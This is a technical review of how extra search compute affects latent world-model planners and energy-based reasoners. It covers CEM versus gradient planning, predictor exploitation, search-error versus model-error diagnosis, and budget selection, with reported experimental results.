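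The success rate doubled between 0.25 and 2.51 TFLOPs, then stayed within three percentage points while compute grew more than sevenfold. The standard error of the 89.1% figure is about two points, so the plateau begins at roughly 2.5 TFLOPs. Two gradient steps on a small pool helped more than using a large pool with no gradient steps.

The table leaves out the computation used to train CriticJEPA's generators on the recorded trajectories, so the comparison with H-JEPA is less direct than it looks. Some of the saving comes from moving computation from inference to training. The CriticJEPA rows share the same generators, so comparing them with each other gives better evidence about the search budget.

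With one of the three world models, Liu and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps while holding the candidates at 25 / 25 / 100. Success was 84.0% with no steps, 94.7% with two, 93.3% with five, 91.3% with ten and 90.7% with 20. They describe two steps as the peak. The early gain is clear, but the later decline could be chance, because each figure comes from 150 episodes and the four-point drop between two and 20 steps has a standard error of about three points.

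On a task with a robot arm and a cube, gradient steps probably lowered the success rate. With the two-level world models, a single learned proposal always succeeded, and so did the best of 100 proposals without gradient steps. With 25 proposals and five gradient steps, success fell to 92%. The smaller pool is unlikely to explain the drop, since a single proposal had always succeeded.

In AntMaze, H-JEPA used most of its compute for upper-level search, which did little to improve success. Replacing only the lowest-level search with learned proposals, without gradient steps, raised success from 72.0% to 84.7% but still used 113 TFLOPs per episode. Replacing the upper-level search as well raised success to 86.7% and cut compute to 1.62 TFLOPs. The search budget of a planner with several levels should therefore be tested separately at each level.

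### Planning without a search

Du, Du and colleagues (2026) go further and remove the search in *Beyond Action Prediction*. Their method, Hindsight Inverse JEPA Planning (HIJP), trains an extra network to take the latent states of two moments from the same recording and output the actions taken at the earlier one. At inference, this network proposes the first block of actions towards the goal, the predictor estimates the resulting state, and the two networks alternate until the plan has five blocks.

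This takes five predicted transitions instead of 45,000. The measured speed-up over LeWM was only 1.9 to 16.5 times, because a graphics processor handles CEM's candidates in parallel. The stated CEM setting also uses 30 rounds on every task, whereas Maes and colleagues used ten outside Push-T, so some of the speed-up on tasks other than Push-T comes from running CEM for more rounds than they did.

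The researchers also ran CEM on HIJP's own encoder and predictor to isolate the value of search. The goal is a state that the recording reached 10 to 75 steps after the starting point, and both planners have the same limit on the number of plans they can make. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Steps to goal | Plans | Reacher, HIJP | Reacher, CEM | Push-T, HIJP | Push-T, CEM | Cube, HIJP | Cube, CEM |
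|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 48 | 40 | 90 | 78 | 98 | 96 |
| 25 | 2 | 92 | 70 | 80 | 74 | 96 | 80 |
| 50 | 4 | 92 | 98 | 66 | 44 | 96 | 58 |
| 75 | 4 | 94 | 94 | 42 | 24 | 96 | 76 |

HIJP averages 82.5% and CEM 69.3% over 600 episodes each, a difference far too large to be chance. HIJP's latent space does not seem to put CEM at a disadvantage, since CEM averages 69.8% on the same three tasks in LeWM's own latent space. CEM beats HIJP only on Reacher (a two-jointed arm) with goals 50 steps away, by three episodes out of 50.

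The result is strong evidence that ranking 9,000 candidate sequences by latent distance can work less well than making one learned guess. The quality of that guess must depend on the recordings. Expert controllers produced the recordings for Push-T and the cube, and HIJP clearly leads on both. The Reacher recordings contain nearly random movements, and the two planners did about equally well there with distant goals. Search may be more useful when the data contain little skilled behaviour to learn from.

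HIJP also had an advantage with distant goals. It was trained on goals up to 75 steps ahead, while CEM compares the goal with states only 25 steps ahead. A plan may have to move away from the goal first, for example to get behind the block before pushing it, and a search with a short horizon would reject such a plan. More candidates would not solve this problem, but a longer horizon might. Du and colleagues kept both the horizon and the CEM budget fixed, so their test doesn't show where CEM plateaus.

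Building a budget curve from separate papers would be risky. With the same numbers of candidates, rounds and steps, LeWM succeeded on 82% of the cube tasks in the HIJP experiments but on about 63% in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

### Planning again

A planner can also use extra compute to replan more often. Maes and colleagues point out that prediction errors build up over a long rollout, and a new image removes the accumulated error. The Reacher results fit this explanation, since both planners did much better with four plans than with one, even though the goal came from later in the recording. But the number of allowed actions also rose from 25 to 100, and because the recorded movements were random, the later goal may not have been much further away. A clean test would keep the goals and the number of actions the same and change only how often the planner takes a new image.

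Longer episodes did little to help a poor planner. When Liu and colleagues extended the Push-T runs from 90 to 150 actions, with replanning along the way, H-JEPA's success rate changed by at most 1.3 points.

Measuring cumulative success can hide a decline in performance as planning continues. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026), which updates the world model during use, reports cumulative success over 20 replans with a gradient planner and 30 in its main comparison. An episode that reaches the goal counts as solved from then on, so the curve cannot fall. Measuring the robot's final position after each budget would show whether further planning also undoes earlier successes.

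### More computation per prediction

The predictor can also have an adjustable budget. *Valdi* (Lindenberg and Chitta, 2026) uses a diffusion model that generates all the future latent states of a plan together. Each denoising step takes one network pass for the whole plan, so the compute for each CEM candidate grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps. Valdi's CEM search maximises predicted rewards plus an estimate of the final state's value, whereas LeWM plans towards a goal image.

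In a simulated car-racing task, one denoising step was enough to match an ordinary one-pass predictor. More steps made the predicted futures more varied but slightly worsened the driving. The evidence is weak because there were only two training runs, each tested on 100 tracks, and the decline was within the variation between runs. The results are better evidence that driving performance levels off after the first step than that extra steps harm it.

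Lindenberg and Chitta attribute the decline partly to training, which used a single denoising step, and partly to CEM, which is poorly suited to predictions that vary so much. In this task, part of the track ahead is hidden, so several futures are possible. If the predictor samples a different future for each candidate, an action sequence can score well just because its predicted road was easy. Testing every candidate on the same set of predicted roads would make the comparison fairer, but would multiply the number of predictions again.

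## Flawed predictors and distances in latent planning

In H-JEPA's maze runs, gradient descent kept lowering the predicted distance to the subgoal for 90 steps, but the actual distance stopped falling after about ten. Two faults can cause such a gap. The predictor may be wrong about action sequences unlike those in its training data, so the plan works only in the model. Or the predictor may be right about where the plan leads, but the latent distance to the goal is small there even though the robot or object is physically far from it.

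An experimenter can tell these faults apart by carrying out each plan and recording the predicted latent distance, the latent distance computed from the final camera image, and the physical distance. If the predictor is flawed, more search lowers the predicted distance while the other two stall or rise. If the latent distance is flawed, more search lowers both latent distances while the physical distance stalls or rises. The success rate stalls or drops in either case. Liu and colleagues measured H-JEPA's actual error in the latent space, so the gap they found comes from the predictor.

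Even with a perfect predictor, a planner can fail if its latent distance ignores walls. Suppose a robot is in one arm of a U-shaped maze and the goal is just across the wall in the other arm. If the whole route is too long for the planning horizon, the best-scoring plan drives the robot against the wall, however many plans the search tries. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem in DINO-WM, whose latent distances were small between some points with no feasible path between them. CEM still reached the goal in eight of ten trials with that model.

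### How gradient descent finds the predictor's errors

Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, measured the predictor's fault directly in DINO-WM. They define the model–simulator gap as

Δ = ‖f(x_T) − f(x_g)‖² − ‖ẑ_T − f(x_g)‖²

where f is the encoder, x_g is the goal image, x_T is the image after the simulator has carried out the plan, and ẑ_T is the predicted final state. A positive gap means that the plan looks better in the model than it is. On 50 unseen trajectories from PointMaze, where a ball has to move through a maze, the gap grew as gradient descent continued. CEM left almost no gap.

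The predictor learns what follows from recorded actions, but gradient descent changes the actions in whatever way lowers the predicted cost. Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons this goes wrong. The changed actions can lead to latent states that the training data didn't cover, where small errors build up from one prediction to the next. The cost surface can also be rough, with poor local minima, because training doesn't require the predictor to respond smoothly to changes in the actions.

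A simple calculation suggests why CEM is less exposed to predictor errors than gradient descent. Suppose an error in the predictor makes the cost appear to change by one unit for each unit of change in any of a plan's 50 numbers. Moving every number by 0.02 in its favourable direction lowers the apparent cost by 1. Moving each number up or down by 0.02 at random typically changes it by only 0.14, because most of the effects cancel. Gradient descent finds the favourable combination in one step, while CEM has to assemble it over many rounds of sampling.

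A growing gap between predicted and actual distance doesn't by itself show exploitation, because the gap can grow without the plan getting worse. For example, if the predicted distance falls from 10 to 2 while the actual distance stays at 10, the gap grows from 0 to 8. Agrawal and colleagues report that gradient descent failed to reduce the actual distance, which fits a plan that stayed the same at least as well as one that got worse.

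### Retraining the predictor

Agrawal and colleagues tried two ways of retraining the predictor. One, Online World Modeling, uses gradient descent to plan from the start of a recorded trajectory to its end, runs the plan in a simulator, and trains the predictor on what happened. This corrects the predictor on the kind of plan gradient descent produces, but requires a simulator.

Adversarial World Modeling needs only the recordings. It looks for small changes to the latent state z and the action a that make the prediction as wrong as possible, then trains the predictor g to give the recorded next state z′ anyway:

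minimise over g the average of max ‖g(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖²

The maximum is over changes δ_z and δ_a in which no number exceeds a set limit. The program approximates the worst change with one gradient calculation, moving each number in the direction that increases the error. Because the target stays the same, the predictor learns to respond less sharply to small changes. Too large a limit would teach it to ignore real differences, and success sometimes fell sharply when the limit on the visual state was half a standard deviation or more.

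In plots of the cost on Push-T, adversarial training gave a smoother surface with a wider basin around the expert's actions, while training on planned trajectories hardly changed the surface's smoothness. The table gives success rates in percent over 50 episodes per task. In Wall, the agent has to pass through a door between two rooms.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online training | Gradient, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
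|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Adversarial training clearly helped gradient planning, by 16 to 34 points. Gradient planning's resulting lead over CEM is less certain, since it amounts to three episodes on PointMaze, five on Reacher and seven on Wall. The two planners also minimised different objectives. The gradient planner's objective included the distance of every predicted state from the goal, with weights chosen for each task, whereas CEM's, as the paper describes it, included only the last state's distance. On two tasks with soft materials, adversarial training brought gradient planning level with CEM for a rope and almost level for a pile of particles.

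The comparison does not include CEM on the adversarially trained model. That run would help show whether the retraining made the predictions more accurate or only made the planning objective easier to minimize by gradient descent.

Online training raised success on PointMaze by 20 points although the model–simulator gap did not shrink, so the gap does not fully predict success. Agrawal and colleagues conclude from the weak results on the other tasks that more data and compute alone will not make gradient planning viable. A single pass over 500 to 6,000 planned trajectories is too small a test to support that conclusion, especially because the planner can find new errors each time the predictor changes.

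### Time against CEM

The main practical advantage of gradient planning is speed. For each plan, Agrawal and colleagues used 100 gradient steps over a horizon of five, which took about as much compute as 1,000 to 1,500 forward predictions. CEM with its usual settings makes 45,000. They report that gradient planning with the adversarially trained model matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time. On Push-T, optimising one plan took from seconds to a couple of minutes with gradients, and from a few minutes to over half an hour with CEM.

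The advantage may be greater when plans contain more numbers. In a test on recordings of human movement, each action had 48 numbers, so a plan of 16 actions had 768. CEM tried only 1,280 candidates in all. At the longest horizon, its plans ended further from the target pose than those of gradient descent, even with the original model. CEM could easily miss good plans with so few candidates in such a large space, so this result is weak evidence about the predictor.

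### Does more search make the plans worse?

Direct evidence of exploitation would be a fixed model whose real performance falls as its search budget increases. Agrawal and colleagues varied the number of gradient steps and CEM candidates on Push-T and plotted success against time. They discuss the plot as a comparison of speed and mention no decline at large budgets.

The experiments on H-JEPA and CriticJEPA provide more direct evidence, but it is thin. The slight declines with more gradient steps in the maze could be chance, and the clearer drop on the cube task comes from a single search setting. All of this evidence concerns gradient steps, which fits the finding that the gap between model and simulator grew under gradient descent but not under CEM.

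Tests with 50 episodes are also too small to settle the matter. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 85% requires about 700 separate episodes at each budget. Reusing the same starts and goals at every budget would probably reduce that number.

### Changing the representation under the same search

Researchers can measure how much a poor cost limits the planner by improving the representation while keeping the planner and its budget fixed, but they can't detect exploitation this way. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, with the LeWM design and the usual CEM budget.

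They target a flaw in training an encoder to make its own outputs predictable. Suppose the actions −1 and +1 lead from the same state to different results, but the encoder maps both results to the same latent state. The predictor can then be perfectly accurate by outputting that latent state for either action, but the planner has no basis for choosing between them.

Inverse dynamics exposes the problem by working backwards. A second network receives the latent states before and after an action and has to name the action. In the example, it receives identical inputs for −1 and +1, so its best guess is 0, with a squared error of 1. More generally, if one action occurs with probability p and the other with 1 − p, the error per action dimension is at least

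p(1 − p) ‖a₁ − a₂‖² / d

where d is the number of values in an action. Training the encoder to reduce this error pushes it to keep the two results apart. The researchers call their version Concat IDM and discard the second network before planning.

They also varied the training scenes by giving each recorded trajectory one of K visual appearances while keeping its physical movements the same. The table gives success in percent, averaged over three training runs.

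| Task | Appearances | Standard training | With Concat IDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 1 | 72.2 | 87.5 |
| Push-T | 24 | 9.1 | 77.2 |
| TwoRoom | 1 | 88.5 | 91.1 |
| TwoRoom | 36 | 53.2 | 97.3 |
| Cube | 1 | 60.9 | 71.1 |
| Cube | 24 | 60.7 | 75.4 |

With 24 appearances on Push-T, the standard model was so misleading that planning ended on average 35% further from the goal than it started, by a measure that combines positions, rotation and speed. With Concat IDM, planning ended 35% closer.

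The size of the improvement depends on an arbitrary choice of which trajectories receive which of the 24 appearances. When Shi and colleagues varied this assignment, success ranged from 5.6% to 61.2% with standard training and from 74.2% to 78.4% with Concat IDM. The benefit is reliable, but the 68-point gain in the table comes from an assignment that was especially bad for the standard model.

Two controls support the explanation. Success fell from 75.5% to 21.1% when the researchers stopped the action error from changing the encoder, and to 9.4% when they shuffled the action labels.

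The improved cost still ranked plans imprecisely. The researchers executed candidate plans on Push-T and compared their predicted latent distances with the actual ones. With Concat IDM, the tenth of plans predicted to be best contained 26% to 28% of the plans in the true best tenth, compared with 15% to 17% for standard training and 10% for random choice. The improvement also depended on familiar appearances. With appearances absent from training, success was only 13.4%, compared with 4.2% for the standard model.

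### Two actions from one state

Recordings can also leave the effect of an action undetermined. Suppose taking action a in state s leads to state s + a, and the controller that made the recordings always chose a = −s/2. Every recorded next state is then s/2. A predictor that ignores the action and outputs s/2 fits all the data, but it predicts the same result for every plan. More recordings from the same controller would not correct this error.

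Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, fill this gap with experiments in the simulator. Their method, Fork-JEPA, restores a recorded state, carries out the recorded action, then restores the state again and carries out a different one. Training compares the predicted difference between the two results with the measured difference:

fork loss = ‖(ĥ_a − ĥ_a′) − (h_a − h_a′)‖²

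Here h_a and h_a′ are the latent states after the two actions, and ĥ_a and ĥ_a′ are the predicted states. Subtracting one result from the other removes the contribution of the shared starting state and leaves the effect of the actions.

A planner can choose the wrong action even when its model correctly predicts the difference between two actions' results. If the true results are 0 and 1 and the goal is 0, the first action is better. Predictions of −1 and 0 have the right difference but favour the second action. Fork-JEPA therefore keeps the ordinary prediction loss on the recorded action, which penalises such a shift. It also adds a "lookback" network that reconstructs the previous latent state from the next one and the action, so that the encoder does not merge different starting states.

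With the same CEM planner, Fork-JEPA raised LeWM's success from 86% to 100% on TwoRoom, from 66% to 80% on Cube and from 92% to 94% on Push-T. The extra experiments added about 1% to the training data on TwoRoom and 0.5% on Cube. On TwoRoom, lookback alone also reached 100% and forks alone reached 88%, so the measured comparisons contributed little there. On Cube, forks alone reached 76% and lookback alone 72%. The gain on Push-T was small partly because the baseline was already 92%, compared with 72.2% in the Concat IDM experiments.

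Wu and colleagues also tested the predictor and the latent distance separately. They executed 64 random plans from each of about 200 starting states per task and compared the predicted ranking of the plans with two actual rankings. The table shows Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) after five action blocks.

| Task | Model | Agreement with actual latent distance | Agreement with physical distance |
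|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| TwoRoom | Fork-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Push-T | LeWM | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Push-T | Fork-JEPA | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Cube | LeWM | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Cube | Fork-JEPA | 0.52 | 0.05 |

In all six rows, the predictions agree better with the latent distance than with the physical distance. On Push-T, LeWM ranked about 87% of pairs of plans correctly by latent distance but only 62% correctly by physical distance. Most of its ranking error there therefore comes from using the latent distance, and a better predictor alone could not remove that error.

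On Cube, Fork-JEPA predicted latent distances better and success rose by 14 points, but its ranking of plans by physical distance stayed barely above chance. The ranking test used plans from CEM's first round, when the arm movements are random and probably seldom move the cube, so the test may miss improvements that matter later in the search.

Planning further ahead helped Fork-JEPA only up to a point. In an artificial world with four zones that each respond differently to the same action, its success rate at crossing between zones was 61% with a planning horizon of 5, 68% with 10, 52% with 15 and 37% with 20. Longer horizons use more computation, but they also give prediction errors more time to build up and give CEM more actions to choose. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, so it doesn't show whether extra search caused the decline.

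### Unstable systems and the choice of planner

A representation can predict well and still omit the part of the system that most needs control. Suppose that at each step, one part of a state grows by 20% unless an action corrects it, while another part halves. If an encoder keeps only the shrinking part, its latent state is easy to predict and approaches zero, as if the system were settling. After 20 steps without correction, the omitted part is about 38 times its original size.

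Toso and colleagues prove that standard JEPA training, which combines next-step prediction with a term that keeps latent states spread out, can reach its minimum loss even when the encoder discards every unstable direction. Their remedy is again inverse dynamics, but over several steps. A network receives the first and last latent states and must reconstruct all the actions in between. For linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, they prove that perfect reconstruction preserves every direction that the actions can reach in that time.

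They tested three controllers on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. CEM and gradient planning search for actions and replan as the pole moves. The third, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), calculates a fixed feedback rule from a linear approximation of the predictor around the upright position. With standard training, LQR failed in all ten trials, but CEM succeeded in all ten and gradient planning in nine or ten, depending on the version. With action reconstruction, all three succeeded in every trial.

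The standard representation therefore contained enough information to balance the pole. The encoder also received the four numbers that describe the cart and pole, so it did not have to infer them from images. LQR failed because the model's local approximation was poor, and replanning made up for that. Both tests were needed, because CEM alone would have revealed no fault in the model and LQR's failure alone might have suggested that the model was useless for control.

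Search could not make up for the flaw in Walker2D, where a simulated two-legged robot has to walk. Toso and colleagues used an improved version of CEM whose starting distribution came from a controller trained to walk. When the planner used the true simulator as its model, the robot covered 14.4 metres on average over ten trials. It covered 9.2 metres with action reconstruction, but only 0.1 and 0.7 metres with the two versions of standard training. Since the search began near actions suited to walking, it may have replaced good plans with worse ones that the flawed model scored more highly. Running the starting controller without search would test this.

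## Telling a failed search from a faulty energy

The planner for the walking robot may have rejected good plans because its model gave worse ones a better score. A planner can also fail because it never tries a good plan. The robot falls in both cases, but more search can help only in the second.

A simple comparison can separate these failures on problems with known answers. When the system returns a wrong answer ŷ, the experimenter computes the energy of a correct answer y* to the same problem:

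- If E(x, y*) < E(x, ŷ), the search failed. This is a search error, and more compute may help.
- If E(x, y*) ≥ E(x, ŷ), the energy is faulty. This is a model error, because even a search that finds both answers has no reason to return the correct one. A better search may also make matters worse by finding similar false minima on problems the system now solves.

Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, calls this the Optimization Verification test and applies it to a program that learns to land a helicopter. If the reward function gives a human pilot's better landing a higher score than the program's, the learning algorithm needs work; otherwise, the reward function needs work. The reference answer has to be better than the program's, but it doesn't have to be the best possible.

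This makes the test practical for latent planners, because a recorded action sequence that reached the goal can serve as the reference. If that sequence has a lower predicted cost than the failed plan, the search failed to find it. If it has a higher predicted cost, the predictor or the latent distance is wrong, and running the failed plan can show which one.

### What the comparison can prove

The table gives invented energies for five problems.

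| Returned answer | Correct answers | Lowest wrong answer | Diagnosis | Effect of more search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, −2 | −5 | −2 | Search error | Should help |
| Wrong, −6 | −5 | −6 | Model error | Can't help |
| Wrong, −2 | −5 | −7 | Search error, with a model error behind it | May help, then hurts |
| Correct, −5 | −5 | −7 | Right only because the search was incomplete | Eventually hurts |
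| Wrong, −4 | −5 and −3 | −4 | Search error | Should help |

When a problem has one correct answer, a diagnosis of model error is conclusive. A diagnosis of search error shows only that the search missed an answer with lower energy. In the third row, comparing −2 with −5 correctly identifies a search error but does not reveal the false minimum at −7. The fourth row would not appear in a study of failures. Finding such cases requires running a much larger search on problems the system already solves.

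In the last row, an experimenter who knew only the correct answer at −3 would wrongly blame the energy. Problems with several correct answers are common. For example, swapping the colours in a valid three-colouring of a graph gives six valid colourings, and a learned energy function may assign them different energies. If a program can check answers, the experimenter can start several descents from known solutions and use the lowest-energy answer that passes the check as the reference.

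Energy-Based Reasoners need a similar step, because their energy depends on a latent state and many latent states can decode to the same board. The reference energy is the lowest among runs that end at the correct board.

We can detect some errors in the energy function from the pool of candidates, without a known solution for comparison. If the pool contains a correct answer but the lowest-energy candidate is wrong, the energy function has ranked them wrongly. If the pool contains no correct answer, as on most of VFScale's mazes with the original training, we need the energy of a known solution to tell whether the search or the energy function failed.

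Some training methods apply the same comparison directly. *ZeroPoint* (2026) describes a hinge loss based on the "most offending incorrect answer", the wrong answer with the lowest energy:

max(0, m + E(correct) − E(most offending))

With a margin m of 1, the problem in the third row would have a loss of 3. A loss of zero means that an exact search would return the correct answer. The hard part is finding the most offending answer. Dai and Du note that a program can evaluate every candidate when there are only a few labels, but that larger structured answers require a combinatorial search.

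### Exact search in machine translation

Machine translation is the clearest case of a limited search hiding a faulty energy. A translation model gives each possible next token a probability, and the product of these is the probability of the whole translation. The negative logarithm of that product can serve as an energy:

E(x, y) = −Σ log P(y_j | x, y_1, …, y_{j−1})

Translation programs usually use beam search to look for a low-energy translation. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the exact minimum instead. Each added token can only raise the energy, so their program could drop a partial translation as soon as its energy exceeded that of the best complete translation found so far.

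They translated 2,169 English sentences into German and scored the results with BLEU, which measures their overlap with a human translation. They counted a search error whenever a method failed to find the lowest-energy output, even if its translation was good. Greedy search, in the first row, takes the most probable token at each step.

| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
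| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's best-scoring translation was the empty string. Beam search never returned an empty translation, so it made a search error on each of them. These sentences account for about nine in ten of its search errors.

The empty string has the lowest energy because every extra token adds energy. If the model gives each token of a good 30-token translation a probability of 0.7, the translation has an energy of 10.7. An empty translation with a probability of only one in ten thousand has a lower energy, 9.2.

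Banning empty outputs did not fix the energy's bias toward short translations. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be more than a quarter as long as the source, many of the best-scoring ones were still less than half as long as the source. When they instead removed the length fault by fixing the length to that of beam search's output, exact search only matched beam search's BLEU on the sentences they could test. A larger network reduced the fault, but the best-scoring translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

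### When the energy fits the data and still fails

Later work found the same fault in larger models. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran exact search on the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA and found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%.

They also showed that this can happen to a perfectly trained model. Suppose a prompt has N equally good answers, and a share ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. A perfect model gives each good answer a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10, so a bad output is the most probable when

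ε > 10/(N + 10)

If a short sentence has 20 good translations, a third of the data would have to be bad for the lowest-energy output to be bad. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts, a bad share of about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ is enough, because the good abstracts together have almost all the probability but each one has very little. The comparison would still correctly indicate a model error, because a search with this energy returns a bad output, but fitting the same data more closely would not help.

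Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, therefore blame the rule of returning the single most probable translation. They recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws many translations and returns the one most similar to the others on average. A rare bad output scores low because it resembles few of the others. Yoshida and colleagues still searched for the most probable output but fixed its length, and the results were nearly always fluent if that length was sufficient. This exact search was feasible only up to 12 tokens.

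The effect of more search also depends on how many correct answers there are. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) used the same network design to compare translation with grammar correction, which allows fewer good answers. Translation quality peaked with a beam of 4 and then fell sharply, while grammar correction levelled off after a beam of 10. Even a beam of 500 missed the lowest-energy translation for over 20% of sentences in every language pair, but beams above 10 always found the lowest-energy correction.

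Solving a Sudoku with one solution resembles grammar correction in that few answers are acceptable. Generating an image from a caption is more like translation, because hundreds of photographs can fit the same caption. A plateau on Sudoku is therefore weak evidence that the same search would be safe for images.

### Settling at a wrong answer

Some iterative systems have no energy to compare, so a user might treat convergence as a sign of success. Ren and Liu (2026) tested this in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which repeatedly applies one network to a latent state and solves 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme.

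HRM's average error over many puzzles falls smoothly with each step, but its error on a single puzzle often stays level for many steps and then drops abruptly to zero. A run that has stopped improving may therefore still succeed. Other runs wander without settling, and some converge to a wrong fixed point.

In one puzzle that Ren and Liu mapped, a right and a wrong fixed point competed. A run that started nearer the right one solved the puzzle in one or two steps. A run that started nearer the wrong one stayed there for many steps or forever. To see why, they counted the conflicts on each board:

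ℰ(ŷ) = Σ_u Σ_d max(0, count(d, u) − 1)

Here u runs over the rows, columns and boxes, and count(d, u) is the number of times digit d appears in u. The measure is zero only on a valid board. It rose slightly and then fell to zero on the way from the wrong fixed point to the right one. By this measure, the wrong answer is a search error, since the correct board scores lower and only a small barrier separates the two. Ren and Liu caution that HRM may not be minimising this measure.

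Restarts helped, as one would expect with a search error. Renaming the digits gives HRM a new input for an equivalent puzzle. With nine renamed versions and a majority vote among the runs that halted, accuracy rose to 73.2%. Adding ten saved versions of the network and training on easier puzzles raised it to 96.9%, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of compute on one trained model.

HRM can also move away from a correct answer after reaching it. On puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it stayed stable about 75% of the time, and in other runs extra steps introduced errors into a board that was already correct. Training on partly solved puzzles fixed this problem.

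Changing the input can remove a wrong fixed point. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives 51 computer-assisted proofs of this in small models for 4 × 4 Sudoku. As the input gradually changes, the wrong fixed point meets an unstable one and both disappear. The cases were selected, so they don't show how often this happens. The proofs also don't establish that the model then finds the right answer.

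When an energy model's descent converges, the result is just as ambiguous, because a small gradient means only that the descent has reached a flat point, usually a minimum. To tell whether a restart might help, one has to compare the energy at that point with the correct answer's energy.

### Does a short descent keep a faulty energy harmless?

Minimising E is the same as maximising −E, so a search can exploit errors in E just as it can exploit errors in a reward. Any protection has to come from where the search starts and how far it goes.

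A short descent can keep the candidate from reaching a false minimum. If the slope of the energy never exceeds G, T noiseless steps of size α move the candidate by at most TαG. For example, three steps of size 0.5 with a maximum slope of 2 move it at most 3 units, so it can't reach a false minimum 4 units away. A nearby correct minimum can also stop the descent before it reaches a false one, as it did for the compact model CRAM on mazes.

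The strongest evidence for stopping early comes from images. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) trained energies with 100 noisy descent steps from random noise. Runs of that length produced realistic pictures, but much longer runs produced oversaturated ones with far lower energy than real photographs. By the comparison test, this is a model error. They found the same defect in earlier image energies. A companion paper, *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019), deliberately uses the short run as an image generator.

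These short runs work because training adjusts the strength of the gradient until a run of the chosen length ends at realistic pictures. The energy need not be right beyond that point. Changing the number of steps or the step size may therefore stop the system from working.

Several common ways of using more compute also remove the protection of staying in one basin. Restarts explore other basins, and selecting the lowest energy among them favours any false minimum they find. The less-trained energy-based transformers sometimes did worse with ten candidates than with two, even though each descent was short. The noise in Langevin dynamics can also carry a run out of its basin. The chance of crossing a barrier of height 5 is roughly e⁻⁵, or one in 150, per attempt, so a short run will probably stay in its basin, but a run with a thousand attempts will almost certainly leave it.

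A small movement can also produce a large error. In the earlier example of a 50-number plan, moving every number by 0.02 along the gradient lowered the apparent cost by 1. A 128 × 128 colour image has 49,152 numbers, so the same movement per number would lower its energy by 983 if the error had the same slope. Following the gradient can therefore lead straight to an adversarial input that looks almost unchanged. This can make local descent riskier than a wider search such as CEM, as the DINO-WM experiments suggest.

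Gladstone and colleagues argue that if the energy landscape is well formed and the optimisation behaves well, descent can still reach the minimum after inaccurate steps, whereas a diffusion model accumulates its errors. On a faulty landscape, the same ability to recover from errors would bring the candidate to a false minimum more reliably.

Limiting descent can therefore prevent a faulty energy from spoiling results at the tested settings, but it does not make a larger search safe. Nijkamp and colleagues showed that better training can make longer descents work. When they continued descents from one training update to the next, used 500 steps per update and tuned the noise, even long runs produced realistic images.

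### Choosing a budget

The following rule uses held-out problems to find a budget that the energy can support:

1. Collect problems with an independent check that plays no part in the search, and split them at random into two halves.
2. On one half, measure performance over a wide range of budgets, varying the number of steps and the number of starts separately.
3. Choose the smallest budget whose result is within sampling error of the best.
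4. On the other half, compare this budget with the smallest and largest ones tested. If it does clearly worse than either, repeat the procedure with more problems.
5. Compare energies on the remaining failures. If most are search errors, test a larger budget or a better search. If most are model errors, improve the energy first.

For step 4, it helps to count the problems that are answered correctly at only one of the two budgets. If the larger budget corrects 5 of 500 answers and turns 20 correct ones wrong, accuracy falls by 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about √25/500, or 1 point.

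Testing the whole range of budgets matters because performance can fall and then recover. HedgeTune, a program by Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the point where stronger selection stops raising true quality. That point is certain to be the best budget only if the quality curve has a single peak.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar rule on best-of-N for language models, with 32 answers per prompt and 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. If the four highest-scored answers were on average worse than a random answer, the rule chose a cap on N using half of the prompts and checked it on the other half.

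Only six combinations, all in code generation, showed this fault across their full set of prompts. For one, accuracy peaked at two candidates and had fallen 5.9 points by 32. For three others, selection lowered accuracy from the second candidate onwards, so the best budget was a single answer. Across the six, the cap raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points over best-of-32. This is good evidence that such a rule can catch harmful selection, though it does not cover longer descent. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as the new measure, so this simpler check may be enough to identify energies at risk.

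A budget chosen for one scorer may not suit another. In another experiment, Gui and colleagues gave a reward model the same 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems but left out the questions. The best N fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy with all 256 answers was 6 points below the new peak. The prompt format changed too, so the missing questions may not be the only cause.

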